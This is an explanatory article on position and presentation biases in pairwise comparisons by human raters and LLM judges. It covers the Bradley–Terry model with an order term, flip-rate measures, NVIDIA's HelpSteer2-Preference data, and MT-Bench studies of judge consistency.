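# Position and presentation biases in pairwise judgements by human raters and LLM judges

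## How two answers are compared, and how bias is measured

A pairwise judgement is a choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with a tie allowed. Developers of language models collect such judgements in bulk because most of the qualities people want in an answer, such as helpfulness and clarity, have no unit of measurement. Food scientists had the same problem decades earlier. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, surveyed the statistics that grew out of taste tests. Nobody can put a number on the flavour of roast pork, but a taster can say which of two samples is better, and tasting many samples in a row tires the senses.

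The choice can also depend on things that have little to do with the answers' quality. Position bias is a preference for the first or the second answer shown, whatever the answers say. Presentation bias is a preference for how an answer is presented (its length, formatting or confident tone) beyond what its content merits. A judge may also favour answers that it or a related model wrote.

Some judges are paid annotators who compare answers under written guidelines. Others are visitors to a public site such as Chatbot Arena, where anyone can type a question, read replies from two unnamed models and vote. Since 2023, much of the work has gone to LLM judges, which are language models prompted or trained to make the same choice. An LLM judge costs far less per verdict than a person, but using one to compare pairs costs more than using it to rate each answer separately. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney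 and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports that scaling a collection of political texts by pairwise comparison takes about 20 times as many calls as rating each text once.

No judge, human or LLM, provides a fixed standard of quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had language-processing researchers label 400 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and the two annotators whose labels they kept agreed on 266 pairs. Such disagreement need not be bias, which is a systematic influence on judgements from something that should not affect them. In Bradley's roast-pork data, one taster preferred the meat from the first of three pig diets in 1 of 10 comparisons and the other preferred it in 7 of 10, most likely because they liked different pork.

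Pairwise judgements have two main uses. The first is ranking AI systems, where small biases matter because the top systems are close together. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that relies on an LLM judge, Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 percentage points in win rate between neighbours in the top ten. The second use is training models on preference data, which are records of which answer a judge preferred.

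Developers train on these records in two common ways. The first is to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people or LLM judges will prefer, usually by giving each answer a score. Developers then adjust a language model so that its answers score highly. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model on the recorded pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point.

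### The Bradley–Terry model with an order term

Rankings and reward models both need a rule that turns many separate choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a paper that Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, although Bradley credits Ernst Zermelo with having proposed it for chess in 1929. Each candidate i has a score s_i, and the model derives the probability of a win from the difference between two scores:

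P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at 0, 0.88 at 2 and 0.12 at −2.

Each candidate has only one score, so that score has to account for all its comparisons. Bradley reanalyses a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. The second version beat the first in 112 of their 140 comparisons (80%). The fitted model gives 83%, because the same scores must also fit both versions' results against the other two. Bradley reports that the model usually fits well in food and consumer testing.

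Nothing in this formula refers to order. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit the standard remedy to Davidson and Beaver (1977), who multiplied the odds of the first item by a constant. In a taste test the constant is the advantage of the sample that comes first, and in sport it is home advantage. Recent work on LLM judges, including *DIAL* (2026) and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, cites the same 1977 paper. On the scale of scores the constant becomes an added term β:

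P(first answer wins) = σ(s_first − s_second + β).

A positive β favours the first slot and a negative β the second.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so a judge without position bias prefers A at odds of two to one, or 66.7% of the time. Let β be 0.405, the natural logarithm of 1.5, so the first slot multiplies an answer's odds by 1.5. With A in the first slot, A wins with probability σ(0.693 + 0.405) = σ(1.098) = 0.75. With B in the first slot, B wins with probability σ(−0.693 + 0.405) = σ(−0.288) = 0.43, so A's probability of winning falls from 0.75 to 0.57.

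The 75% alone does not show how much of A's advantage came from quality, because it fits both a quality gap of 0.693 with β at 0.405 and a gap of 1.098 with no position bias. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that judging the pair in both orders separates quality from position bias, provided that a constant lean towards one slot is the judge's only bias. The log-odds of A winning are 1.098 when A comes first and 0.288 when it comes second. Half their sum is the quality gap, 0.693, and half their difference is β, 0.405. An LLM judge normally returns a verdict without a probability, so in practice the estimate requires many swapped pairs. Averaging the two win rates gives 66.1%, slightly below the 66.7% implied by the quality gap, and the shortfall grows with β (see "What showing each pair in both orders corrects").

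The calculation also needs a record of which answer came first. Preference data often record only which answer was preferred and which was rejected. Liu and colleagues point out that relabelling the winner as A erases the slot information needed to estimate β. Reward models and DPO ordinarily use the Bradley–Terry formula without β. The section "How biased comparisons change the models trained on them" covers how this affects the trained model.

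The simplest way to handle ties is to count each one as half a win for each side, which Butler and Whelan say can work well in practice if the aim is only to estimate strengths. Forbidding ties loses information. Suppose that judges who must choose prefer A 60% of the time. It may be that 60% of them really favour A and 40% favour B, or that 30% favour A, 20% favour B, and the other half see no difference and split 60:40 when forced to choose. Zhang and colleagues show that no number of forced choices can distinguish these two situations.

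### What belongs to the display and what belongs to the answer

Position depends on how the answers are displayed, so an experimenter can control for it by randomizing the order of each pair or by showing every pair in both orders. Changing the order cannot remove the effects of length, formatting, tone or authorship, because these belong to the answer and stay the same in either position.

The algebra makes this plain. Liu and colleagues extend the formula with terms for length and model family. Keeping just the length term, the quantity inside σ becomes

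s_first − s_second + β + λL,

where L is the logarithm of the first answer's length divided by the second's, and λ is the judge's liking for length. When the answers trade places, the score difference changes sign and so does L, but β stays as it was. Half the difference between the two orders therefore still isolates β. Half the sum gives the score difference and the length effect added together. In the worked case, the 0.693 could be quality alone, or it could be 0.4 of quality and 0.293 of liking for length, and no number of further swaps would decide between the two.

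A longer answer may be better because it covers a case that the shorter one leaves out, and a numbered list may make a procedure easier to follow, so a judge who tends to choose such answers may be judging well. Presentation bias is only the part of the preference that exceeds what the content merits. Measuring it requires holding the content constant or controlling for it statistically across many pairs that vary in length and quality.

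Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used the first approach. In 50 of the pairs, one answer is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge should declare a tie. In another 25 pairs, the short answer is a mechanically truncated copy of the long one, so the long one should win. A judge that prefers longer answers regardless of content chooses the longer one in both sets, whereas a judge that attends to content chooses it only in the second.

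Even edited pairs can confound position with presentation. In Soumik's original formatting pairs, which set the same content in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) against plain prose, the markdown version always came first, so a preference for the first slot would have looked like a preference for markdown. He later added mirrored pairs and averaged over the two positions. His expanded answers were also unevenly placed, appearing first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so he counted how often the longer text was preferred, whichever slot it was in.

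Authorship is harder to isolate, because nobody can change an answer's author and keep everything else the same. If a strong model's judge often favours that model's answers, the answers may simply be good. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, the obvious measure of a judge's preference for its own model family correlated at 0.95 with the strength of that family's answers, so it mostly measured quality. "Judges and their own answers" covers the corrections for this.

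### Measures of position bias

Position bias, at least, can be tested cleanly by showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs this way and returns 200 verdicts, with no ties. It picks the same answer both times in 60 pairs, whichever answer is shown first in 30, and whichever is shown second in 10. A second judge also picks the same answer both times in 60 pairs, but it picks the first answer shown in 20 of the others and the second in 20.

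| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins in both orders | 60 | 60 |
| First slot wins both times | 30 | 20 |
| Second slot wins both times | 10 | 20 |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| Net first-slot preference | 0.20 | 0 |
| \|P(first) − 0.5\| | 0.10 | 0 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap positions. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) similarly defines a flip as a change in which response the judge prefers. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges* (a separate study from Soumik's paper of the same title), report the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same. They call this position consistency, and it is 60% for both judges here.

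The net first-slot preference is the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second. Each of the 60 consistent pairs gives one verdict to each slot. For the first judge, the other pairs add 60 verdicts for the first slot and 20 for the second, so the first slot wins 120 of 200 verdicts and the net preference is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. For the same judge, the measure |P(first) − 0.5| is 0.10. This measure is half the size of the net preference and doesn't show its direction, so a figure of 0.10 in one study and 0.20 in another may describe the same behaviour.

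One number is not enough to measure position bias. The second judge's verdict depends on the order, or on luck, in 40% of pairs, but it favours neither slot overall. If every pair appears in only one order, the first judge would help whichever system comes first more often, while the second would add error to the ranking without helping that system.

Most other scores are rearrangements of these. One ignores the consistent pairs and reports the share of flips towards each slot, which is 75% towards the first slot for the first judge. Shi and colleagues object that this penalises reliable judges. The objection is fair, because a judge with only 4 flips in 100 pairs, 3 of them towards the first slot, also gets 75%, although its net preference is only 0.02. Their own score, preference fairness, runs from −1 for a judge that always takes the first slot to 1 for one that always takes the second.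 Without ties, the products in its formula reduce to second-slot flips minus first-slot flips, and the first judge scores −0.20, which is its net preference with the sign reversed.

All these tallies depend on which pairs the experimenter chose. Strictly, the net first-slot preference, D, is the probability of choosing the first answer minus that of choosing the second when both are equally good. With β at 0.405 and equal answers, the first slot wins 60% of the time and D is 0.20. If the same judge sees pairs whose scores differ by 3, the better answer nearly always wins, and the measured difference over both orders drops to about 0.04. A test set full of easy pairs can therefore make a biased judge look fair. Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers, as the formula would lead us to expect even if β stayed constant.

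Soumik avoided the problem by showing judges two identical answers, so that any preference had to come from the slot. This measures D directly but can miss bias, because a judge may notice that the texts are the same and call a tie, yet still lean towards one slot when two different answers are close in quality.

Chance can also make a judge give conflicting verdicts. If a judge has no position bias and picks the better answer with probability p each time, independently, its two verdicts on a pair will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.72 that is 40%, split evenly between the slots, which matches the second judge's record to within rounding. So the second judge may have no position bias, or it may have a strong bias toward the first slot on some kinds of question and toward the second on others. Shi and colleagues saw the direction change like this when one judge moved between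 tasks. The first judge's 30 against 10 is much harder to explain by chance, because if both slots were equally likely to be favoured, a split that lopsided would occur only about twice in a thousand tries.

The expression 2p(1 − p) can never exceed one half, and Awuni and colleagues use this limit as a test. Verdicts reversed on 55.4% of pairs across their four families of judges, and on 78.8% for Google's Gemma, which independent noise of this kind cannot produce. Below one half, the flip rate alone can't distinguish position bias from noise, so the experimenter has to repeat the comparison without swapping to see how often the verdict still changes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) did so with the judges' settings fixed and the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, at zero. For one judge, the rate of change across identical re-runs was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other.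 (The paper also calls this a flip rate, although the order of the answers stays the same between re-runs.) If a judge with so little noise had a 40% flip rate under swapping, position would account for nearly all of it.

Some judges are less consistent. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined experiments in which language models chose between human-written and model-written texts. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% and 49% of the time. Taken alone, the 11% run would have suggested a heavy bias towards the second position, and the 49% run almost none.

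## Human annotators and answer order: HelpSteer2-Preference

Human raters can also favour one position, although researchers have measured this far less often than in language models. In one of the few published measurements, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators of an NVIDIA dataset preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Whether this gap of 5.1 percentage points reflects annotator bias depends on how the answers were ordered.

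### How the annotators compared two answers

The prompts and answers come from an earlier NVIDIA dataset, which Wang, Dong and colleagues describe in *HelpSteer2* (2024). It has 10,681 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Each prompt has two answers from different sources. Most answers came from three generations of NVIDIA's models, and the rest came from Mixtral, another company's model, or from human writers. About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, judged the answers.

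Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, labelled Response 1 and Response 2. They scored each answer in turn on five scales, including helpfulness and correctness, before comparing the two. The choices ran from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie because NVIDIA wanted annotators to state a preference. Annotators could also reject both answers as invalid. The guidelines gave top priority to following the prompt's instructions, then to correctness, formatting and clarity. If two answers seemed equally good, annotators had to prefer the shorter one.

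Three to five annotators judged each pair. NVIDIA scored their verdicts from −3 to 3, kept the three most similar ones, and rounded their average to a whole number. Annotators could not vote for a tie, but 22% of the tasks ended in one because of this rounding. For example, two votes of −1 and one of +1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0. NVIDIA also dropped the 10% of tasks on which the three most similar verdicts were more than two points apart.

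### Two explanations for the 5.1 points

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. With roughly 9,100 tasks, the gap would typically be about one percentage point in either direction if neither slot had an advantage.

Wang and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is a recency effect, in which the answer annotators read later makes the stronger impression. The other, unrelated to the annotators, is that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

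Random assignment of answers to slots would have ruled out the second explanation, because the stronger answer would then have come first about as often as second. Neither paper mentions random assignment when describing how NVIDIA collected the data, and the suggestion about stronger models would make little sense if the authors had known the slots were random. So the 5.1 points can't be read as a measurement of human position bias.

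A small imbalance could produce the whole gap. Suppose the stronger source wins 51.5% of tasks, loses 26.6% and ties the rest, and the annotators have no position bias. If the stronger source's answer comes second in 60% of pairs, Response 2 wins 41.5% of tasks and Response 1 wins 36.6%, almost exactly what NVIDIA found. The shorter-answer rule could also have contributed, if second answers happened to be shorter.

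Most of the gap, 3.7 of the 5.1 points, comes from tasks where the overall verdict was only "slightly better". We would expect this pattern from a weak bias toward the second answer, but also if the models that supplied more of the second answers were only slightly stronger. The separate helpfulness scores have a similar gap, with the second answer scoring higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. This makes it unlikely that annotators were just picking the second answer when the form forced them to choose. The scores can't tell us which of the two main explanations is right, though, because annotators scored the answers one after the other, and a recency effect could have raised the second score as well.

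HelpSteer2-Preference calls the gap small compared with the 25% to 75% that earlier work had found for LLM judges. But these are different measures. The LLM figures come from swapped pairs, as a flip rate does, while NVIDIA's gap is a net preference.

### Stockings, weights and tones

An older study gives reason to take the recency explanation seriously. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers inspected the stockings from left to right and held off choosing until they had looked around.

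This experiment avoids the problem with NVIDIA's data, since identical stockings cannot differ in quality. It still differs from judging written answers, because people chose among four items rather than two and the stockings gave them no basis for a choice. It therefore shows how large the position effect can get when quality gives no guidance.

In the stocking experiment, none of the shoppers mentioned position when explaining their choices, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them when the experimenters asked directly. NVIDIA's annotators also had to explain their choices, in writing. Wang and colleagues found that only 5.9% of these explanations discussed stylistic qualities such as friendliness, and took this as a sign that their guidance had kept annotators focused on substance. The stocking experiment is a reason to be wary of that inference, because people may not mention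 an influence they are unaware of.

Order also affects much simpler judgements. In the nineteenth century Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics (the experimental study of sensation), made tens of thousands of comparisons between lifted weights and found that the order of lifting shifted the results. Psychologists call this the time-order error. Its most common form is judging the second of two equal stimuli to be greater. Fechner corrected for the error by lifting the weights in both orders and averaging the results, which is essentially what people now do with LLM judges.

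The error can also go the other way. The psychologist Åke Hellström explained this with a model in which people average each stimulus with a reference level formed by recent experience, giving the two stimuli different weights. Suppose the reference level is 50, the first tone has a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 1. If both tones have a loudness of 60, the listener compares 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 with 60, and the second sounds louder. If both have a loudness of 40, the listener compares 42 with 40, and the first sounds louder.

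If answers worked like tones, raters would favour the second slot when both answers were good and the first when both were poor, and an average over a whole dataset could hide these two opposite biases. The comparison is doubtful, though, because a tone is gone when the next one starts, whereas an annotator can usually scroll back and reread the first answer.

### When a few annotators cause the lean

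So far the suspected bias has been one that raters share. A dataset can also lean because a few people click the same side again and again. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators in Crowdsourced Ranking*, built a model to find them. If annotator a sees item i on the left and item j on the right, the model is

y = θ_i − θ_j + γ_a + ε.

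Here y is 1 if the annotator chooses the left item and −1 if they choose the right, θ is an item's score, and ε is random error. The term γ_a corresponds to β in the previous section, but each annotator has their own value. A positive value means the annotator favours the left.

The model assumes that γ is zero for most annotators. Without this restriction, fitting a separate term for everyone would produce a little apparent bias in nearly everyone, just from noise. The fitting procedure starts with every γ at zero and gradually lets terms become non-zero, beginning with those that have the most evidence. To decide where to stop, the researchers give each annotator's term a decoy, an artificial variable with matching correlations but no real effect. If decoys start entering the model ahead of the real terms, the procedure has begun to fit noise. The researchers set the cut-off so that about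 10% of flagged annotators should be false alarms. In simulations with 50 biased annotators among 150, the procedure found between 48 and 50 of them on average, with a false-alarm share close to the target.

They then tried it on real data. Ninety-four volunteers made 14,011 comparisons between photographs of faces, saying which person was older. The method flagged 17 of the 94. Three had clicked only one side, and the others had mixed behaviour, which might come from clicking a favourite side when tired or unsure. A companion paper from the same team, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, ranks the ten most position-biased annotators in the same data:

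| Rank | Left clicks | Right clicks | Share on the favoured side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 270 | 75% |
| 2 | 191 | 9 | 96% |
| 3 | 213 | 66 | 76% |
| 4 | 110 | 15 | 88% |
| 5 | 79 | 1 | 99% |
| 6 | 79 | 5 | 94% |
| 7 | 63 | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 60 | 3 | 95% |
| 9 | 74 | 25 | 75% |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

The top-ranked annotator made 360 comparisons, so the evidence of a preference for one side is strong, even though that preference was not the most extreme. The tenth-ranked annotator always chose the left response, but made only 40 comparisons.

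Of the 17 flagged annotators, 11 favoured the left and 6 the right. Together they made 1,096 left clicks and 549 right clicks. If the other 77 annotators were perfectly balanced, these 17 would still give the whole dataset a lean of 3.9 percentage points to the left. This is close to NVIDIA's 5.1 points, so an average lean of this size does not necessarily mean that the typical rater is biased.

Correcting for the flagged annotators changed the order of some closely ranked faces and brought the ranking closer to the order of their true ages, which were known. The companion paper also gives each annotator a personal ranking of the faces, and its average error on held-out comparisons fell from 0.572 to 0.446. Some of that drop may come from the personal rankings, so it doesn't show how much the position terms contributed.

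Position bias sometimes comes from the form that annotators fill in. In another of the team's datasets, people compared the quality of distorted images. The researchers examined one reference image in detail and found that all 20 flagged annotators favoured the left, with 13 choosing it every time. When the researchers checked the website, they found that the left button was selected by default.

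### Raters who saw each pair twice

None of these datasets shows whether the same person would change their mind if the answers were swapped. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They recruited 75 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and divided them into 25 groups of three, with one question per group. Each worker judged 15 pairs of model-written answers to that question, and the same 15 pairs in reverse order, for a total of 2,250 judgements across all workers. The workers opened answer A, then answer B, and chose the one that was more coherent and better matched a reference answer. They could not declare a tie.

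Koo and colleagues counted how often a worker chose the first answer in both orders, and how often the second. They report only the higher of the two rates, which was 20%. That is below the 25% expected in each direction from a worker who flipped a coin every time.

The 20% is hard to interpret without the rate in the other direction. If that rate was close to zero, the workers had a net slot preference of about 0.20. If it was also close to 20%, they had a flip rate of about 40% and no net preference, like the second judge in the previous section's table, and noise alone could explain the result. So the study shows that any net preference in this setting was at most about 0.20 in size, but does not establish that the workers had one.

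Memory may also have affected the result. The reversed copies were in the same batch of 30 as the originals, and all 30 concerned the same question. A worker who recognised a pair could repeat the earlier choice and look more consistent than they were. The instructions told workers that each set differed from the previous one, which may have encouraged them to read each set afresh but wouldn't have stopped them from remembering earlier pairs.

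Papers from 2025 and 2026 contain few direct measurements of position effects in people's votes on AI answers, and some figures that look like such measurements are not. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined 27,734 pairs from three collections of human votes. They assigned the answers to sides A and B at random after people had voted, so the human votes must split about evenly between the sides, however biased the voters were. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence in persuasion, gives the shares of human annotators who chose the first and second options. The correct option came second in most of the cases they saw, so the paper warns that these shares partly reflect getting the answer right.

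### Remedies for people

The easiest remedy is to put each answer in a random slot and record which slot it was in. If NVIDIA had done this, the stronger models would have been spread evenly over the two slots, and the 5.1 points would have measured the annotators' position bias. Randomising stops that bias from systematically helping one model, though it doesn't correct individual verdicts.

It also matters whether all raters see a pair in the same order. Suppose two answers are equally good and each rater has a 55% chance of choosing the one shown second. If three raters see the same order, the second answer wins the majority vote 57.5% of the time, so voting makes the bias slightly worse. If each rater gets a random order, neither answer has an advantage.

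Showing people the same pair in both orders gives more information, but it doubles the cost, and people may remember their first answer. Leaving a few days between the two viewings should help. Giving the two orders to different people avoids the memory problem and measures the group's position bias, but it can't show how often any one person's preference would reverse with the order. Either way, human raters need the same check for noise as LLM judges, with some pairs repeated in the same order.

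Screening works best on annotators with the strongest position bias. A simple cut-off on left and right clicks is too crude, as Xu and colleagues show with two annotators who judged which of two texts was harder to read. Both clicked left all six times. One agreed with the overall ranking on five of the six pairs, and may just have been shown the harder text on the left. Xu and colleagues' method flagged only the other annotator, who agreed on three.

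A bias that all annotators share is much harder to screen out. When Scale AI collected the original ratings, it removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and NVIDIA then kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair. These steps should catch someone who always picks the same side, but raters with the same mild bias tend to agree with each other, so they pass. Xu and colleagues' model can also miss a shared bias, because it assumes that most people have none. Checking annotators individually would not help much either. NVIDIA's dataset has about 25 written justifications per annotator, and with 25 verdicts each, a person who picks the second response 55% of the time is practically indistinguishable from one who favours neither position.

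## LLM judges and answer order: MT-Bench, 2023 to 2026

An LLM judge normally has no memory of earlier comparisons, so an experimenter can swap two answers and immediately repeat the question. This makes position bias much easier to measure in models than in people. Many tests of this bias use MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding.

### The first swap tests

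Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. To test for position bias, they ran GPT-3.5 twice on each question, which gave them pairs of similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 was the most consistent, followed by GPT-3.5 and then Claude v1. When a judge's verdicts on the two orders conflicted, all three favoured the first answer more often than the second.

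In the same year, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that answer order could decide which model won. They compared ChatGPT with Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, and used ChatGPT as one of the judges. ChatGPT rated Vicuna the winner when Vicuna's answers came second, and itself the winner when the order was reversed. Shi and colleagues note that the 2023 study also found fewer conflicting verdicts when the judge's scores for the two answers were further apart.

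### Fifteen judges and the quality gap

In a follow-up study, Shi and colleagues collected over 150,000 judgements from 15 judges. On MT-Bench, they compared each of 30 models with an early version of Vicuna. On DevBench, a set of software-design tasks, they compared answers from ten models with human-written solutions.

They first checked whether the judges gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated. They sent each prompt three times at a temperature of 1, so the verdicts could vary, and measured repetition stability, the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. GPT-4 scored 0.97 on MT-Bench, and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.95.

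These scores make the judges look more consistent than they are, because even a judge choosing at random would average 0.75. With two options and three runs, the chance that two runs disagree is twice the difference between the score and 1, or at most twice if ties are allowed. For GPT-4 this gives about 6%, but swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 18% of pairs. The figures are 10% and 30% for Claude 3 Opus, and 6% and 38% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison is approximate because the stability scores come from a smaller sample of pairs, but random variation between runs can't explain most of these flips.

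The other two measures were position consistency and preference fairness. A positive fairness score means a lean towards the second slot. Both measures depended heavily on the task. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on 57% of MT-Bench pairs, with a fairness score of 0.18. On DevBench its consistency fell to 23% and its fairness score rose to 0.75, so it chose the second answer in both orders on about three quarters of pairs. Llama 4 Scout's fairness score rose from 0.05 on MT-Bench to 0.88 on DevBench. GPT-4 shifted from almost no lean on MT-Bench (0.02) to a mild preference for the first slot on DevBench (−0.13).

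Shi and colleagues' main finding was that judges are less consistent when the answers are closer in quality. They measured the quality gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 0.5, counting a win in both orders as one win and a tie or a conflicting pair of verdicts as half a win. On MT-Bench, every judge was least consistent for models with win rates near 0.5 and more consistent towards both extremes.

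Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a judge contradicts itself on 60 of 100 pairs when the answers are swapped. Each of those pairs counts as half a win, so even if the model wins the other 40, its win rate is 0.7 and the gap is only 0.2. A large gap therefore guarantees high consistency. But a model could also win 50 pairs in both orders and lose the other 50 in both orders, which would give perfect consistency with no gap, so the drop in consistency near 0.5 is a real finding about judges.

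Shi and colleagues also used regression to see which factors best predicted a judge's consistency and which position it favoured. On MT-Bench, the quality gap between the answers and the identity of the judge predicted consistency about equally well. The favoured position depended far more on the judge than on the quality gap. Answer length hardly mattered for either measure.

### Twenty-one judges in 2026

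*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent test. They collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges in March and April 2026, at temperature 0. They measured position bias as |P(first) − 0.5| on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, each shown in both orders. For 17 of the judges, they also repeated every comparison three to five times on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs with objectively correct verdicts.

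The table lists ten of the judges. Test–retest reliability measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same answers again in the same order. It is corrected for chance agreement, and a score of 1 means perfect consistency.

| Judge | \|P(first) − 0.5\|, MT-Bench | Test–retest, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
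| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.889 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.935 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.916 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

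Norman and colleagues conclude that frontier models tend to have less position bias than small, cheap ones, but there are clear exceptions. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 0.083, well above the smaller GPT-5.4-mini at 0.013. The measure has no direction, so the table doesn't show which slot any of these judges favoured.

#### Repeating a biased verdict

Qwen 3 8B had the best test–retest reliability of all 17 judges and the highest position-bias score. These results are compatible, although Norman and colleagues call the combination the consistency–bias paradox. Test–retest runs keep the answers in the same order, so any advantage a position has is present in every run. A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdicts in every run, but would change its verdict on every pair when the answers were swapped.

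Comparing re-runs in the same order with runs in swapped order shows how much of a judge's flip rate is due to order. Norman and colleagues report that single runs of Qwen 3 8B matched the majority verdict for the same pair 99.5% of the time, so two runs in the same order disagreed at most about 1% of the time. Swapping the answers changed 18.9% of its verdicts, so nearly all of those changes came from the order. For GPT-5.4-mini, re-runs could disagree up to 11.4% of the time, close to its flip rate of 13.7%, so most of its flips may be noise.

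#### A problem with the bias scores

The position-bias scores are inconsistent with the flip rates. A pair with the same winner in both orders adds one verdict to each slot, so only flipped pairs can move P(first) away from 0.5. If there are no ties, or if each tie counts as half a win for both sides, the score |P(first) − 0.5| can therefore be at most half the flip rate. Nine of the 17 judges exceed this limit. For example, Qwen 3 8B has a flip rate of 18.9%, which limits its score to 0.095, but its reported score is twice that.

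Ties are one possible cause. MT-Bench judges could declare a tie, and Norman and colleagues do not say how they counted ties in this measure. Suppose a judge has no position bias and calls 20% of comparisons a tie. If those ties stay in the total without counting for either side, each slot wins 40% of the time and the judge scores 0.10. Some scores in the table may therefore partly measure how often a judge declares a tie. DeepSeek V3.2 is a likely example, because its score of 0.094 is among the highest but its flip rate is barely above what re-running could produce. The flip rates are safer evidence, especially when compared with the re-runs.

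#### Harder pairs and switched-off reasoning

The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, the harder set. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 12.7% to 38.0%. Four of the 17 judges flipped less often on JudgeBench. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about two fifths, to around 2%, and those for GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7 fell by smaller proportions.

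This makes sense if position bias depends on the quality gap that the judge can detect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer on about 96% of JudgeBench pairs, so they could usually detect the gap. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly on 66% and GPT-4o-mini on 68%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a judge can't tell which of two answers is right, even a small lean towards one slot can decide the verdict. Position bias can therefore affect the verdict on a pair with one judge but not with another.

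Norman and colleagues also switched off the judges' built-in reasoning (the hidden working many recent models do before they answer) wherever the provider's settings allowed it. They did this to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. The results may not apply to the same models with reasoning on. GPT-5.4's 0.083, for example, was measured with reasoning effort set to none.

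Some of the differences between models may also come from their different reasoning settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 with a small reasoning allowance of 128 tokens (short pieces of text), while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 with none. Before testing the newest models, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all score below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and it was the only one of the three with a reasoning allowance. This suggests that a little reasoning helps, but the evidence is weak, because the models differ in many other ways and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.004 with its reasoning disabled.

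### Why the studies disagree

Soumik found position bias scores of at most 0.04 for all five of his judges and calls the bias negligible. He suggests that better training has reduced it since the early studies. But Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always chose the second of two news summaries. The studies used different measures, pairs and prompts.

| Study | Pairs | Verdict requested | Result |
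|---|---|---|---|
| Soumik | 50 pairs of identical answers | A, B or tie, with reasoning | Net slot preference of at most 0.04 for five judges |
| Norman and colleagues | 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons | A, B or tie | Claude Haiku 4.5: \|P(first) − 0.5\| of 0.041 |
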